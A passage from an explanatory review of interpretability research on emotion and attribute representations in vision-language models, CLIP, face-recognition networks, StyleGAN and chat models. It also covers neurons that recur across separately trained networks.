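The two vectors for each emotion are at right angles, but the cosines between emotions are the same in both sets. Anger and sadness have a cosine of −0.28, and happiness has a cosine of −0.6 with both. Set B is set A after a quarter turn, which changes (x, y) into (−y, x). We could work out this rule from happiness and anger alone, then use it to predict the position of sadness in set B. If sadness were at (0.6, 0.8) in set B, the prediction would fail, because the predicted and actual vectors would have a cosine of 0.

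Xing and colleagues ran the same test on the real vectors. They found the rotation that best matched five of the emotions, applied it to the sixth, and measured the cosine between the predicted and actual vectors. They repeated this with each emotion left out in turn and averaged the cosines. Five vectors can't fully determine a rotation in 4,096 dimensions, so the researchers chose the smallest of the rotations that fit equally well.

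Leaving one emotion out is essential. When they fitted and tested a rotation on all six emotions, the cosines between text and images rose to between 0.89 and 0.98, but even random directions in place of the image vectors gave 0.86. In the test on the omitted emotion, random directions scored about zero. The table shows the range of results across the three models:

| Sources compared within one model | Cosine without rotation | Cosine for the omitted emotion |
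|---|---|---|
| Two sets of stories | 0.60 to 0.71 | 0.59 to 0.73 |
| Two sets of images | 0.30 to 0.68 | 0.27 to 0.66 |
| Stories and images other than RAF-DB | 0.16 to 0.31 | 0.29 to 0.53 |
| Stories and RAF-DB | 0.15 to 0.26 | 0.08 to 0.21 |

The researchers repeated the test 500 times with shuffled emotion labels. For images not from RAF-DB, all 27 comparisons with stories scored more than two standard deviations above the shuffled average. For RAF-DB, only four of the nine comparisons did, and in eight of the nine, rotating the vector gave a worse prediction than leaving it unchanged.

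The omitted emotion's examples had contributed to the average subtracted from the other five, so it was not entirely new to the test. The test shows that relations within a fixed set of six emotions carry over from text to images, but not that the method could locate an emotion the researchers had never measured. The shuffled versions had the same weakness, so that weakness cannot explain why the real labels did better.

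The difference between reading and seeing does not fully explain the low cosines in the table. In Ministral-3, AffectNet faces and generated scenes had a cosine of only 0.30, although both are images. But most pairs of image sources were closer than that, and all pairs of story sources were much closer, so a change of modality also seems to lower the cosine.

### How different vectors can have the same effect

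To see whether the vectors affect a model's judgement, Xing and colleagues added them to the residual stream at every patch of a photographed face. They scaled each vector to half the stream's average length and asked how the person felt. The table shows the average change in the log-probability of the added emotion and, after the slash, of the other five, using AffectNet faces:

| Model | Vectors from faces | Vectors from stories | Random directions |
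|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL | +4.96 / −1.43 | +4.77 / −1.09 | +0.19 / +0.24 |
| InternVL3.5 | +2.19 / −0.52 | +1.88 / −0.36 | +0.11 / +0.11 |
| Ministral-3 | +1.29 / −0.19 | +1.20 / −0.23 | +0.02 / −0.02 |

A rise of 4.96 multiplies a probability by about 140, and a fall of 1.43 cuts it to about a quarter. The story vectors worked almost as well as the face vectors, even though they were not rotated first and had cosines of only 0.20 to 0.25 with the face vectors.

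An invented example shows how this is possible. Let the text vector for anger be (0.5, 0.87, 0) and the image vector be (0.5, 0, 0.87). Both have a length of about 1, so their cosine is about 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. If later layers use only the first position to classify emotion, adding either vector raises the value they use by 0.5. The second position might carry information specific to stories and the third information specific to faces, but neither affects the classification.

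Attention had to carry the vectors' effect from the image patches to the later token where the model produces its answer, so the vectors could not have worked simply by making the word "angry" more likely. This also fits the results on RAF-DB faces, where the rise in Qwen3-VL was 5.97 when the researchers added the vectors at layer 14 of 36, but 1.19 at layer 31. Zhang and colleagues found that information about an image's emotion moves to later tokens as it passes through a smaller version of this model, so changing the patches at a late layer should have less influence.

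This kind of transfer does not seem to require a shared layout. Vectors from stories raised the added emotion by 6.07 on RAF-DB faces, more than the 5.34 from RAF-DB's own vectors, even though the RAF-DB layout matched the story layout poorly.

The effect was fairly specific to emotion. In Qwen3-VL, adding RAF-DB emotion vectors changed the predicted emotion for 47 per cent of faces on average, but the predicted gender for only 2 per cent. The rate of emotion changes ranged from 79 per cent for anger to 13 per cent for disgust. The new answer was not always the intended one. In a test on 3,500 AffectNet photographs, the disgust vector changed the answer to "disgusted" in fewer than 1 per cent of cases, while the other vectors produced the intended answer in 14 to 60 per cent.

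The vectors also affected a judgement that involved no emotion words. Adding anger or fear made Qwen3-VL more likely to choose "dangerous" over "safe", and adding happiness had the opposite effect. But the vectors were less specific about whose emotion they represented. On AffectNet, adding a vector raised its emotion by 2.37 when the question was about the person in the photograph, but also by 1.61 when it was about the AI assistant and 1.63 when it was about someone absent.

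To test whether Qwen3-VL normally relies on these directions, the researchers removed the five dimensions that distinguish the six emotions. Accuracy on AffectNet faces that the model had usually labelled correctly fell from 98.6 to 78.1 per cent. Removing five random dimensions had no such effect, but the researchers did not match the two removals for size. The model still labelled most of the faces correctly, so it can also recognise emotions from information outside those dimensions.

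All these experiments changed how a model judged faces, so they do not show whether a vector derived from faces would change how the model reads text. *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (2026) provides some evidence on this from models that generate both text and images. It reports that vectors from either modality can steer generation in the other, whereas earlier work had found that image vectors transferred poorly to text. It also reports that the text and image vectors for many concepts point in similar directions, unlike the emotion vectors in Xing and colleagues' models.

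### Moving vectors between models

The vectors for the same emotion in Ministral-3 and Qwen3-VL had cosines of about zero, as expected for separately trained models. But for all seven sources, a rotation fitted on five emotions predicted the sixth emotion's vector better than with shuffled labels, with average cosines of 0.13 to 0.45.

Xing and colleagues then looked for a rotation that did not depend on emotion vectors at all. They gave both models the same 3,000 ImageNet photographs and recorded the activations in two tables, X for Ministral-3 and Y for Qwen3-VL, with one row per photograph. After centring both tables, they found the rotation R that minimised

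sum of squared differences between XR and Y

They then applied R to Ministral-3's emotion vectors and added the results to Qwen3-VL. For comparison, they fitted another rotation on neutral faces. The effects are again changes in log-probability on AffectNet faces:

| Vectors added to Qwen3-VL | Cosine with its own vectors | Effect on added emotion | Effect on other emotions |
|---|---|---|---|
| From Ministral-3, without rotation | 0.00 | +0.04 | +0.18 |
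| From Ministral-3, random rotation | 0.02 | +0.02 | +0.09 |
| From Ministral-3, fitted on ImageNet | 0.47 | +3.33 | −0.45 |
| From Ministral-3, fitted on neutral faces | 0.70 | +4.11 | −0.77 |
| Qwen3-VL's own | 1.00 | +4.96 | −1.43 |

This is strong evidence of causal transfer between models. A rotation preserves the angles among the vectors, so the fitting could not have created a matching layout. The ImageNet photographs may include some expressive people and animals, but the fitting used no information about which emotion any of them showed.

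The same ImageNet rotation also worked for vectors from text. After rotation, Ministral-3's vectors from the Qwen3-Max stories had a cosine of only 0.29 with the corresponding vectors in Qwen3-VL, but adding them raised the corresponding emotion by 3.01. The vectors therefore transferred both between models and from stories to faces.

The emotion vectors of Qwen3-VL and InternVL3.5 were already similar before rotation, with cosines of 0.71 for AffectNet and 0.93 for the Qwen3-Max stories. Adding InternVL3.5's unrotated face vectors to Qwen3-VL raised the corresponding emotion by 4.83. With a rotation fitted on ImageNet, the increase was 3.89.

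This is probably because the two models contain related language models. Xing and colleagues state that the language model in InternVL3.5 is based on Qwen3. The two models are therefore not independent examples of the same layout. This pair also makes up a third of the comparisons behind the 0.95 median between models, although agreement was also high for pairs that included Ministral-3.

### What the models share

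To isolate what the vectors have in common, the researchers rotated the vectors from all three models into one frame and averaged each emotion's vectors over the 21 sets. The differences among the six "consensus" vectors span at most five dimensions. They split each of Qwen3-VL's AffectNet vectors into a part inside these dimensions and a part outside them, then scaled both parts to the same length. Adding the inside part raised the vector's emotion by 5.39, slightly more than adding the whole vector had, and adding the outside part raised it by 1.00.

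This resembles the invented example, in which the two anger vectors had equal effects because of their shared component. But the remainder of the real vectors did have some effect, since random directions outside the five dimensions raised the added emotion by only 0.19.

After alignment, the shared differences among emotions accounted for 31 to 33 per cent of the variation in the vectors. Average differences between models and between modalities each accounted for less than 1 per cent, which was almost inevitable because the researchers had already subtracted each set's average. The remaining two-thirds of the variation includes the more relevant differences, such as disgust lying near happiness in one source and near anger in another.

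Xing and colleagues also tested the consensus vectors on two sizes of Gemma 3, a Google model that had no part in their construction. They fitted a map to each version on ImageNet and steered more weakly than before, at a tenth of the stream's average length:

| Vectors added | Gemma-3-12B | Gemma-3-27B |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma's own | +3.66 | +4.04 |
| Consensus | +3.35 | +3.16 |
| Best of the three single models | +2.15 | +2.14 |
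| Random directions | −0.03 | +0.39 |

The consensus vectors had cosines of only about 0.4 with Gemma's own vectors, yet had 78 to 92 per cent of their effect. They also worked better than vectors from any single model, possibly because averaging over models and sources removes the peculiarities of each.

### Adding speech

Researchers can also test for shared structure by training a probe on one kind of input and testing it on another. Wang, Dang and colleagues did this with Qwen2.5-Omni in *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best* (2026), using 125 texts, 125 recordings and 125 images divided equally among anger, calm, fear, joy and sadness. A probe trained on recordings identified the emotion of 55.8 per cent of the texts, and one trained on images identified 56.8 per cent, compared with 20 per cent expected from guessing. Probes transferred better than chance between all three kinds of input, but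 less well to recordings and images than to text.

A probe trained on one modality has to work in the other without the rotation allowed when comparing layouts. Its partial success therefore fits the low but positive cosines that Xing and colleagues found in other models. Wang and colleagues also found that moving a probe from one collection of text to another lowered its accuracy by 16.49 percentage points. Changing the modality lowered it by a further 26.09 points, so the change of collection doesn't explain the whole loss.

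Most of what transferred in Qwen2.5-Omni concerned valence and arousal. When Wang and colleagues removed these two axes, accuracy fell to 17.6 per cent, about the same as guessing. Valence and arousal alone would do little to separate anger from fear, since both are unpleasant and intense. In a second model, Phi-4-Multimodal, the arrangement was only partly present, and only joy replicated well.

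Joy was also the easiest emotion to steer. Adding a joy direction to Qwen2.5-Omni raised the probability of joy that an automatic classifier assigned to the model's replies by 0.55 for text prompts, 0.67 for speech and 0.33 for images. When GPT-5.5 judged replies to a larger set of text prompts, the joy direction raised joy by 0.25, but the sadness and anger directions each raised their target emotion by only about 0.02. In MiniCPM-o-4.5, steering towards joy had no clear effect.

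Probes transferred to text most accurately at Qwen2.5-Omni's last layer, but steering with the joy direction there had no more effect than steering with a random one. At layer 18 of 28, the joy direction raised the classifier's reading by 0.15, though the margin of error just included zero. The layout measured where emotions are easiest to read may therefore differ from the one that shapes the model's answers. Xing and colleagues reduced this problem by measuring and steering at nearly the same depth.

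### Whether the layout comes from text

The language model inside a vision-language model has usually learned from text before it receives any images. It may therefore already have a layout for emotions, and later training may fit images into that layout. In *Textual Steering Vectors Can Improve Visual Understanding in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025), vectors computed in a text-only language model also influenced the multimodal model built from it, so some directions evidently survive the later training.

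This would explain why story vectors can change the interpretation of a face. It also limits what the transfer between Ministral-3, Qwen3-VL and Gemma 3 can show. The three may agree because their language models learned from similar writing. If so, their agreement is not evidence that vision and language arrive at the same layout independently. Researchers could separate these explanations by comparing emotion vectors from a text-only model with those from a vision network trained without captions.

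*Nine Emotion Centroids* (2026) comes closer to this by using separate networks for text, images and sound. The researchers represented each emotion with about 50 images, such as contented dogs for tenderness and rotting fruit for disgust. They found a valence axis in each network, and the axes for text, images and sound corresponded better than random directions did. But the audio network had learned to match sounds with written descriptions, which the researchers believe is why its valence axis was so clear. A match on valence alone is also little evidence that the finer relations between emotions match.

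Six emotions give only 15 distances, too few to test those relations thoroughly. Moving disgust and fear changes 9 of them, which helps explain why RAF-DB could look almost unrelated to the other sources while its vectors still identified most emotions well above chance. The 171 emotions studied in Claude Sonnet 4.5 would give 14,535 distances, including those between close neighbours such as grief and sadness. But photographs would have to show such emotions clearly enough for people to agree on the labels. Xing and colleagues chose their six partly because existing collections of faces were already labelled with them.

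## Do gender, age and other attributes follow the same pattern as emotions?

Attributes last longer than emotions. Someone's expression can change between photographs, while their gender and origin usually stay the same. Almost any photograph of a person also gives some evidence of gender and age, whereas a text may contain only indirect evidence, such as a mention of a retirement party. Both differences could affect how a network represents attributes.

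### People and places in CLIP

CLIP's image network has single neurons for attributes as well as emotions. Goh and colleagues found "person trait" neurons for gender, age and facial features such as moustaches. They call a neuron a gender neuron if it responds both to people who present as that gender and to concepts associated with it. A neuron for parental status responds to children's toys and drawings and to the words "mom" and "dad". Another neuron responds to rainbows, the Pride flag and the word "LGBT", though the researchers saw no evidence that CLIP infers sexual orientation from faces.

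CLIP tends to represent ethnicity through neurons for regions of the world. A region neuron responds to place names, architecture, clothing, wildlife and the faces of the region's most common ethnicity. Many also respond to the region's location on a world map, even an unlabelled one. To estimate how many region neurons there are, Goh and colleagues counted those whose five most activating written words were all geographic. They found 64 in their main model, or 2.5 per cent. This count misses neurons whose top words are less obviously geographic, such as "hockey" for Canada, so they estimate the share at about 4 per cent by a conservative definition and up to 8 per cent by a looser one. Only about 4 per cent of the region neurons are for Africa, which has roughly 15 per cent of the world's population.

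The researchers examined one of these, an East Africa neuron, using more than 400 pictures and the same blind labelling as for the mental illness neuron. The strongest activations came from flags, country names and other national symbols. Medium activations, which are much more common, came mostly from pictures of people of African descent.

Goh and colleagues suggest that this reflects how much evidence each sign provides. Suppose that 5 per cent of all pictures come from the region. If people of African descent appear in 90 per cent of those pictures and 10 per cent of the rest, seeing such a person raises the probability that a picture comes from the region to 32 per cent. If one of the region's flags appears in 2 per cent of its pictures and 0.01 per cent of the rest, seeing that flag raises the probability to 91 per cent. Someone who looked only at the pictures that activate the neuron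 most would therefore think that it detects flags and country names, and miss its usual response to ethnicity. The neuron's label is also approximate, since the word that activates it most is "Ghana", a country in West Africa.

Fortune (2021) reported that CLIP can recognise photographs of San Francisco, and often the neighbourhood, although OpenAI found no neuron for the city or for California. CLIP must represent such places through combinations of neurons, as it does for jealousy and boredom. The evidence for attribute neurons also mainly shows what activates them. Goh and colleagues do not report changing a gender or region neuron and measuring how CLIP then classifies photographs of people.

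### Gender in face-recognition networks

Networks that learn only to identify people can develop neurons for attributes. *Deeply learned face representations are sparse, selective, and robust* (2014) described such neurons three years before the sentiment neuron was reported. Some of the 512 neurons in the last feature layer were active for one sex, race or age group and mostly inactive for others, and a single neuron could identify some attributes with about 97 per cent accuracy. Neurons were less selective for "youth" and "middle aged". The researchers point out that a collection may include the same person at both ages, so these categories are less useful for telling people apart.

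Diniz and Schwartz (2021), in *Face Attributes as Cues for Deep Face Recognition Understanding*, compared single neurons with whole layers. They trained six face-recognition networks, then fitted classifiers for 40 attributes to the networks' activations. They also retrained the networks on attribute labels to see how well the same design could do:

| Attribute | Best single neuron | Best whole layer | Network retrained on attributes |
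|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 96.2% | 97.7% | 98.2% |
| Eyeglasses | 96.1% | 98.3% | 99.5% |
| Smiling | 83.4% | 90.4% | 91.3% |
| Average of all 40 | 77.4% | 83.1% | 90.2% |

The best neuron for gender makes less than a quarter as many errors as the best neuron for smiling. The whole layer also does worse on smiling than on gender. For both attributes, using the whole layer instead of the best neuron removes about 40 per cent of the errors. The networks therefore seem to retain more information about gender than about smiles, without concentrating it much more in a single neuron. The sentiment neuron was more dominant, since adding the other units removed only 10 to 28 per cent of its errors.

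The training task can explain why the networks retain more about gender. Gender helps distinguish people, while a smile is a distraction because the same person may smile in one photograph and frown in another. Accuracy also fell in the deeper layers for attributes that vary between photographs of one person, such as mouth position.

Some of the best neurons for eyeglasses were least active when a person wore glasses. Maximising such a neuron's activation would produce a face without glasses, so a search based on the pictures that activate it most could easily misidentify it.

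Parde, Hill and colleagues (2020) got a very different result in *Single Unit Status in Deep Convolutional Neural Network Codes for Face Identification*. They studied the 512 units in the top layer of another face-recognition network, using 22,357 pictures of 3,531 people. A linear classifier using all the units identified gender with 91.1 per cent accuracy. About 72 per cent of the units responded differently to men and women, but gender explained only 0.45 per cent of the variation in an average unit's activation and 4.1 per cent in the best unit's. With equal numbers of men and women and normally distributed activations, the best unit alone would identify gender correctly about 58 per cent of the time.

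In this layer, then, gender lies along a direction across many units. Depth may be part of the reason. Diniz and Schwartz found that in the middle layers of their networks, a few neurons did almost as well as the whole layer. They did much worse in the last layers, where Diniz and Schwartz suspect that neurons become specialised for identity. Depth can't be the whole explanation, because the 2014 network had selective neurons in its last feature layer. About half of the activations in that layer were zero or close to it, and this sparsity may make separate neurons for separate attributes more likely. None of these studies switched off the gender neurons to see whether the network became worse at recognising people.

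### Single channels in an image generator

Image generators allow a more direct test, because changing a unit changes the picture. *StyleSpace Analysis* (Wu, Lischinski and Shechtman, 2020) studies StyleGAN2, a network that turns random numbers into realistic images. Each layer produces many channels, which are grids of values like those produced by the filters in a vision network. Each channel has its own style parameter, a number that controls the channel's strength. The version that generates portraits has 6,048 of these parameters, plus others that mainly affect colour.

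To find the channel for an attribute such as grey hair, the researchers took 1,000 generated portraits that clearly showed it. They measured how far each style parameter was from its average over all portraits, in standard deviations, and calculated

relevance = |average deviation| / spread of the deviations

Suppose two parameters are both 2 standard deviations above average in the grey-haired portraits. If their spreads are 0.5 and 2, their scores are 4 and 1, so the parameter that is consistently high ranks above the one that is high only in some portraits.

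The researchers then changed each of the 30 top-ranked parameters and inspected the results. For 16 of 26 attributes, at least one parameter changed the attribute without obvious side effects. They found exactly one such parameter for gender, which altered a person's apparent gender but not their hairstyle. They also found one specific to smiling. They found none for "young" or "chubby", perhaps because age and weight affect many parts of a face at once. Judging the side effects was partly subjective, and a suitable parameter could have ranked below the top 30.

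StyleGAN2 also shows how much a network's design matters. It computes the style parameters from an intermediate vector in which each number influences many channels. Wu and colleagues measured how completely a single number controlled each attribute, on a scale from 0 to 1. The style parameters scored 0.87 and the intermediate vector 0.57, although both carried nearly all the information about the attributes. Controlling each channel separately gives the channels preferred axes, much as the gates did for the units of the 2017 review model. *Attribute-Specific Manipulation Based on Layer-Wise Channels* (2023) also reports that only a tiny fraction of StyleGAN's channels relate to attributes.

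### A user's attributes in a chat model

The evidence for attributes in today's language models resembles the evidence for emotions, in that some directions both carry information about an attribute and affect what the model writes. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, studied how the chat model LLaMa2Chat-13B represents its user. They used language models to write 13,900 conversations with imaginary users of a given age, gender, education level or socioeconomic status.

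They trained two kinds of linear probe on the residual stream. For the reading probes, they added "I think the gender of this user is", or the equivalent for another attribute, and used the activations at the end of that phrase. For the control probes, they used the activations at the end of the user's own message. They then steered the model with each probe's direction and generated pairs of replies with opposite settings, such as an adolescent and an older adult. Another language model, GPT-4, judged which reply matched which setting, for 30 questions per attribute:

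| | Age | Gender | Education | Socioeconomic status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading probes: accuracy | 98% | 94% | 96% | 97% |
| Reading probes: successful steering | 90% | 80% | 87% | 93% |
| Control probes: accuracy | 96% | 91% | 93% | 95% |
| Control probes: successful steering | 100% | 93% | 100% | 97% |

Guessing would match the replies correctly half the time, and a general disturbance of the model would do no better. The control probes were slightly less accurate but steered better, so the best direction for reading an attribute isn't necessarily the best for changing behaviour. When Wang and colleagues steered joy in Qwen2.5-Omni, they likewise found that the best layer for reading an emotion isn't necessarily the best for steering it.

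The control probes also show that the information was present before the added phrase that prompts for it. But both kinds of probe read the stream at a single token, so they do not show whether the model represents a user's gender continuously or only when it becomes relevant, as with the emotion vectors in Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Steering exposed stereotyped behaviour. When asked about travel to Hawaii, the model normally mentioned both direct and connecting flights. After Chen and colleagues used steering to set the user's socioeconomic status to low, its answer was that there were no direct flights. When one participant in their user study made the same change, a request for a ten-day trip to the Maldives produced an eight-day itinerary.

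The probes were less accurate for the study's 19 real participants. After six turns, their accuracy averaged 78 per cent across age, gender and education. Accuracy over all turns was 70.4 per cent for men and 58.6 per cent for women. The imaginary users may have been easier to classify because the models that wrote them were instructed to make the attribute show. Accuracy with real people improved as conversations went on, as one would expect if each message gives only a little evidence.

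The probe's reading could predict the model's behaviour even when the probe was wrong about the user. It classified one man as a woman, and the model suggested dresses to him, so the reading apparently matched how the model was treating him.

### Neurons for gender and for stereotypes

*Understanding and Mitigating Gender Bias in LLMs via Interpretable Neuron Editing* (2025) describes two kinds of neuron that contribute to gender-biased predictions in language models. "Gender neurons" respond to words such as "nurse" and "guard" and shift the probabilities of "woman" and "man". "General neurons" respond to the marker at the start of a text and also support ordinary tasks, so removing them would also harm the model's performance on those tasks.

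The gender neurons may have more than one function. *GKnow* (2026) separates stereotypes from factual gender, which is specified by a sentence's wording. The researchers zeroed the 10 or 50 neurons that contributed most to stereotyped predictions in each model. This weakened the stereotypes but also significantly impaired predictions in sentences that did specify a gender. A model might therefore appear less biased because it has become worse at using gender in general.

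*Neuron-Level Interventions for Gendered and Gender-Neutral Generation in Language Models* (2026) reports more selective control in Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1. The researchers identified neurons for three categories of gendered wording, then kept one category's neurons active and switched off those for the other two. The share of words from the chosen category stayed the same or rose slightly, while the other shares fell or barely changed. But the researchers had already set the models to write in the chosen category, so the experiment mainly shows that switching off neurons can suppress the alternatives, not that the remaining neurons could produce the chosen wording on their own.

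All these interventions involve groups of neurons. As with emotions, they don't show that a single neuron in a transformer can control an attribute the way one unit controlled sentiment in the 2017 network.

### Culture in models that read and see

Vision-language models have groups of neurons that affect their answers to questions about particular cultures. Zhao, Choenni and colleagues (2025), in *Finding Culture-Sensitive Neurons in Vision-Language Models*, tested three models on multiple-choice questions about pictures of things such as traditional foods, clothing and landmarks. They defined 25 cultures by country and language, sometimes combining several, but asked every question in English to avoid finding neurons for languages instead of cultures.

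They ranked the MLP neurons by how far their firing rate for one culture exceeded the second-highest rate, one of the methods that later worked well for emotions in speech. They then switched off the top 1 per cent for each culture and tested the model on new questions. The table shows the average change in accuracy, in percentage points:

| Model | Same culture | Other cultures | Random neurons |
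|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | −5.52 | −0.64 | −0.19 |
| Pangea-7B | −4.33 | −0.72 | +1.02 |
| LLaVA-v1.6-Mistral-7B | −1.39 | −0.63 | −0.50 |

The effects are fairly specific in the first two models and weak in LLaVA. Selecting neurons by entropy had a larger effect in LLaVA, but it reduced accuracy by 4.4 points for every culture. Switching off the neurons for one culture sometimes also affected performance on related cultures. For example, switching off the neurons for Egypt noticeably changed the model's performance on questions about Oromo culture in Ethiopia.

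The losses are smaller than those for emotions in speech, where switching off 0.5 per cent of neurons lowered Qwen2.5-Omni's score on the matched emotion by more than 13 points. The difference may be due more to the tasks than to the neurons. Identifying a sweet from one region of India requires specific knowledge, and many unrelated facts could count as knowledge of the same culture, whereas every question about angry speech has the same answer.

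These neurons resemble CLIP's region neurons more than its gender and age neurons, because they concern places and customs as well as people. Zhao and colleagues selected the neurons by their combined activity on picture tokens and word tokens, and switched them off for both kinds of token, so the experiment doesn't show whether the same neuron responds to a picture of a dish and to its name.

### When attributes and emotions become entangled

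CLIP's codes for emotion words sometimes include attribute neurons. The code for "confident" includes the overweight neuron, and the code for "accepted" includes the LGBT neuron. Suppose two people have the same expression, but the overweight neuron activates at 2 for one and 0 for the other. If the caption "I feel confident" gives that neuron a weight of 0.3, the neuron adds 0.6 to the first person's match score and nothing to the second's. This could change which emotion CLIP assigns to a face, though Goh and colleagues didn't test CLIP on such pairs of photographs.

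An emotion and an attribute can also share a neuron. One CLIP neuron responds to pictures of the words "terrorism", "horror" and "afraid", and also to "Islam" and "Muslim". To check whether this association extended beyond one neuron, Goh and colleagues compared the activations of many neurons for written words, after subtracting the average over 10,000 English words. Among words that did not contain "terror", "Muslims" was the most similar to "terrorist", with a cosine similarity of 0.52.

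Switching off a neuron like this might weaken the association, but it could also make CLIP worse at recognising harmless references to Islam. The damage to factual gender in *GKnow* shows that the risk is realistic. A neuron for a sensitive subject also doesn't necessarily make a model's behaviour prejudiced. Goh and colleagues suggest that CLIP's neuron for "toxic" content could help it match hateful pictures with captions that reject them.

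Directions can sometimes separate what neurons combine, but they can also entangle attributes. When Wu and colleagues used an earlier method to move StyleGAN's intermediate vector along a direction for grey hair, the faces also gained wrinkles. Changing a single style parameter instead made the hair grey without ageing the face.

The emotion vectors that Xing and colleagues tested in Qwen3-VL rarely caused this problem, changing the predicted gender of only 2 per cent of faces. But bias in emotion recognition would more often involve the opposite effect, where a person's apparent gender changes the emotion the model reports. Researchers could test for this by using StyleGAN's gender control to change the apparent gender of a portrait, checking that people still see the same expression, and then asking a vision-language model how the person feels.

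## Do separately trained networks arrive at the same structure, and why would they?

The emotion vectors that worked across vision-language models came from networks whose language models were probably trained on similar text, so they don't show whether networks with less in common would develop the same structure. To test this, researchers have matched single neurons across networks and compared how whole networks organise their representations of the same inputs.

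### Neurons that recur

Goh and colleagues looked for recurring neurons in four CLIP models. Donald Trump was the only person for whom they found a neuron in every model. Every model also had an Australia neuron, but some had no neuron for the United Kingdom, which seemed to fall under a broader Europe neuron instead. Some models had one neuron for Africa, and others had several.

How often a place appears in the training data does not fully explain these differences. The researchers suggest that neurons vary more between models when what they represent fits within a broader category. Australia is both a country and a continent, so it has no obvious broader category. By the same reasoning, one network might have separate neurons for fear and disgust while another has a single neuron for unpleasant states, even if both networks can tell the two emotions apart. But the recurring neurons that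 Goh and colleagues describe are for people and places, so applying this reasoning to emotions remains a guess.

The sentiment neuron reappeared when other researchers retrained the 2017 review model. To see how common such recurrence is, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, compared five copies of GPT-2 that differed only in their random starting weights. They ran 100 million tokens of text through each copy and correlated the activations of every neuron in one copy with those of every neuron in the others. For each neuron they calculated

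excess correlation = best correlation with a neuron in another copy − best correlation after randomly mixing that copy's neurons

and averaged the result over the other four copies. Suppose a neuron's best match has a correlation of 0.8, and its best match among the random mixtures has a correlation of 0.2. The excess is 0.6, above the 0.5 that the researchers required to call a neuron universal. The subtraction matters because a neuron could correlate fairly well with some mixture of neurons even if the networks had no individual neurons in common.

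In the medium-sized GPT-2, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons (about 1.3 per cent) were universal, compared with 4.16 per cent in the small GPT-2 and 1.26 per cent in Pythia-160M, another small language model. Gurnee and colleagues regard this comparison as close to the most favourable case for finding matches, because the copies had the same design and training text.

The percentage of neurons that count as universal depends heavily on the threshold. In *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025) found that 5.71 per cent of neurons in the small GPT-2 passed the 0.5 threshold three-quarters of the way through training, compared with 11.33 per cent at 0.4 and 2.41 per cent at 0.6. More than 80 per cent of universal neurons remained universal at later stages of training.

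Nandan and colleagues also report that zeroing all the universal neurons changed the model's predictions substantially, while zeroing all the other neurons changed them very little, even though these made up about 95 per cent of the total. Much of the effect of zeroing the universal neurons came from the first layer, and Gurnee and colleagues had found that many universal neurons in the first two layers respond to a particular word or part of a word. The result may therefore reflect word recognition more than abstract concepts.

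The other universal neurons in GPT-2 included ones for letters of the alphabet (18 of the 26 had their own), grammar and position in the text. Three responded to places in Canada, Japan and Latin America, much like CLIP's region neurons. Gurnee and colleagues list no family of emotion neurons, but this is weak evidence that none exist, because they sorted neurons with several hundred automatic tests, mostly for properties such as spelling and parts of speech. They acknowledge that many interpretable neurons remained uncategorised.

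### Matches across different kinds of vision model

*Rosetta Neurons* (2023) describes a harder test with eight vision models that differed in design and training. Some classified objects or learned from unlabelled pictures, three generated images, and only CLIP had learned from captions. The researchers paired two neurons if each was among the other's five closest matches and both responded to the same parts of the same pictures. They then grouped the neurons that responded to the same thing.

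The researchers typically found around 50 shared concepts for each set of pictures, including noses, hands, outlines and the colour red. Most of the models were trained without captions, so such neurons can recur without text. The researchers attribute the matches to structure in the visual world. But their examples are mostly objects, parts and simple visual properties, and the researchers do not report what share of neurons matched.

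Correlation can also make a match look more meaningful than it is. One pair of neurons responded where a dog's tongue would normally be, even in a picture that did not show the tongue. Two networks could share a "happiness" neuron in the same loose sense if both had learned where smiles usually appear.

### Why some neurons recur and most do not

Some of the same researchers later extended the method to language models with up to about 30 billion parameters and vision models with up to 5 billion. Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, matched language models with other language models and vision models with other vision models. They required each neuron to be the other's single closest match, and found that

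number of matched neurons = c × (number of neurons)^α

with α between about 0.5 and 0.7. A tenfold increase in neurons therefore gives about three to five times as many matches, so the matched share falls to between a third and a half of what it was. Untrained networks had few matches and showed no such trend.

To explain this, Dravid and colleagues treat a network as having a limited capacity for giving concepts their own neurons. They define a concept's isolation as the ratio of the variation it causes in its best neuron to the variation caused by other concepts mixed into that neuron. The network then maximises

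sum of (importance × log(1 + isolation))

while total isolation stays within a budget proportional to the number of neurons. Importance means how much the concept helps with the training task. The logarithm makes further improvements to a clean neuron less valuable.

If two concepts have importances of 4 and 1, the best solution with a budget of 3 gives all of it to the first concept. With a budget of 8, it gives them 7 and 1. A larger network therefore isolates more concepts and also makes the neurons for the most important ones cleaner. Neurons dominated by one important concept should recur because other networks isolate that concept too, while neurons that mix many minor concepts should differ because each network can mix them in its own way.

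Dravid and colleagues built this model to explain the trend, so the fit is weak support for the model. The model also predicts that matched neurons should become more selective in larger networks, and the researchers found that they do. In one example, they used a single matched neuron in Pythia-6.9B to pick out JavaScript from code in several programming languages. Its F1 score was 0.98, compared with 0.09 for an unmatched neuron that also responded to JavaScript. One neuron in a transformer can therefore identify a category of text almost perfectly, as the 2017 unit did for film reviews, although the JavaScript example was hand-picked.

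If the capacity explanation is right, fear or joy would be less likely to get its own neuron in a model trained on the whole internet than sentiment was in a model trained on product reviews, because more features would compete for neurons. Using a larger model might not help. In larger Pythia models, the texts that most activated the matched neurons were more often code and mathematics and less often general prose and conversation, which probably contain most emotional language.

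DINOv3 was an exception, with no clear relation between its size and its number of matches. Dravid and colleagues suspect that an extra constraint in its training changed how its neurons were organised. Yet Gjølbye and colleagues found that printed words had meaningful directions in this same family of models. A network can evidently represent the same meanings as others without having many matching neurons, so it makes sense to compare whole representations too.

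### The Platonic representation hypothesis

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argue that neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. They reason that a photograph and a caption are two partial records of the same event, so a sufficiently capable network should recover the same underlying structure from either. Their main evidence is that as vision and language models get larger, they increasingly represent the same items as similar.

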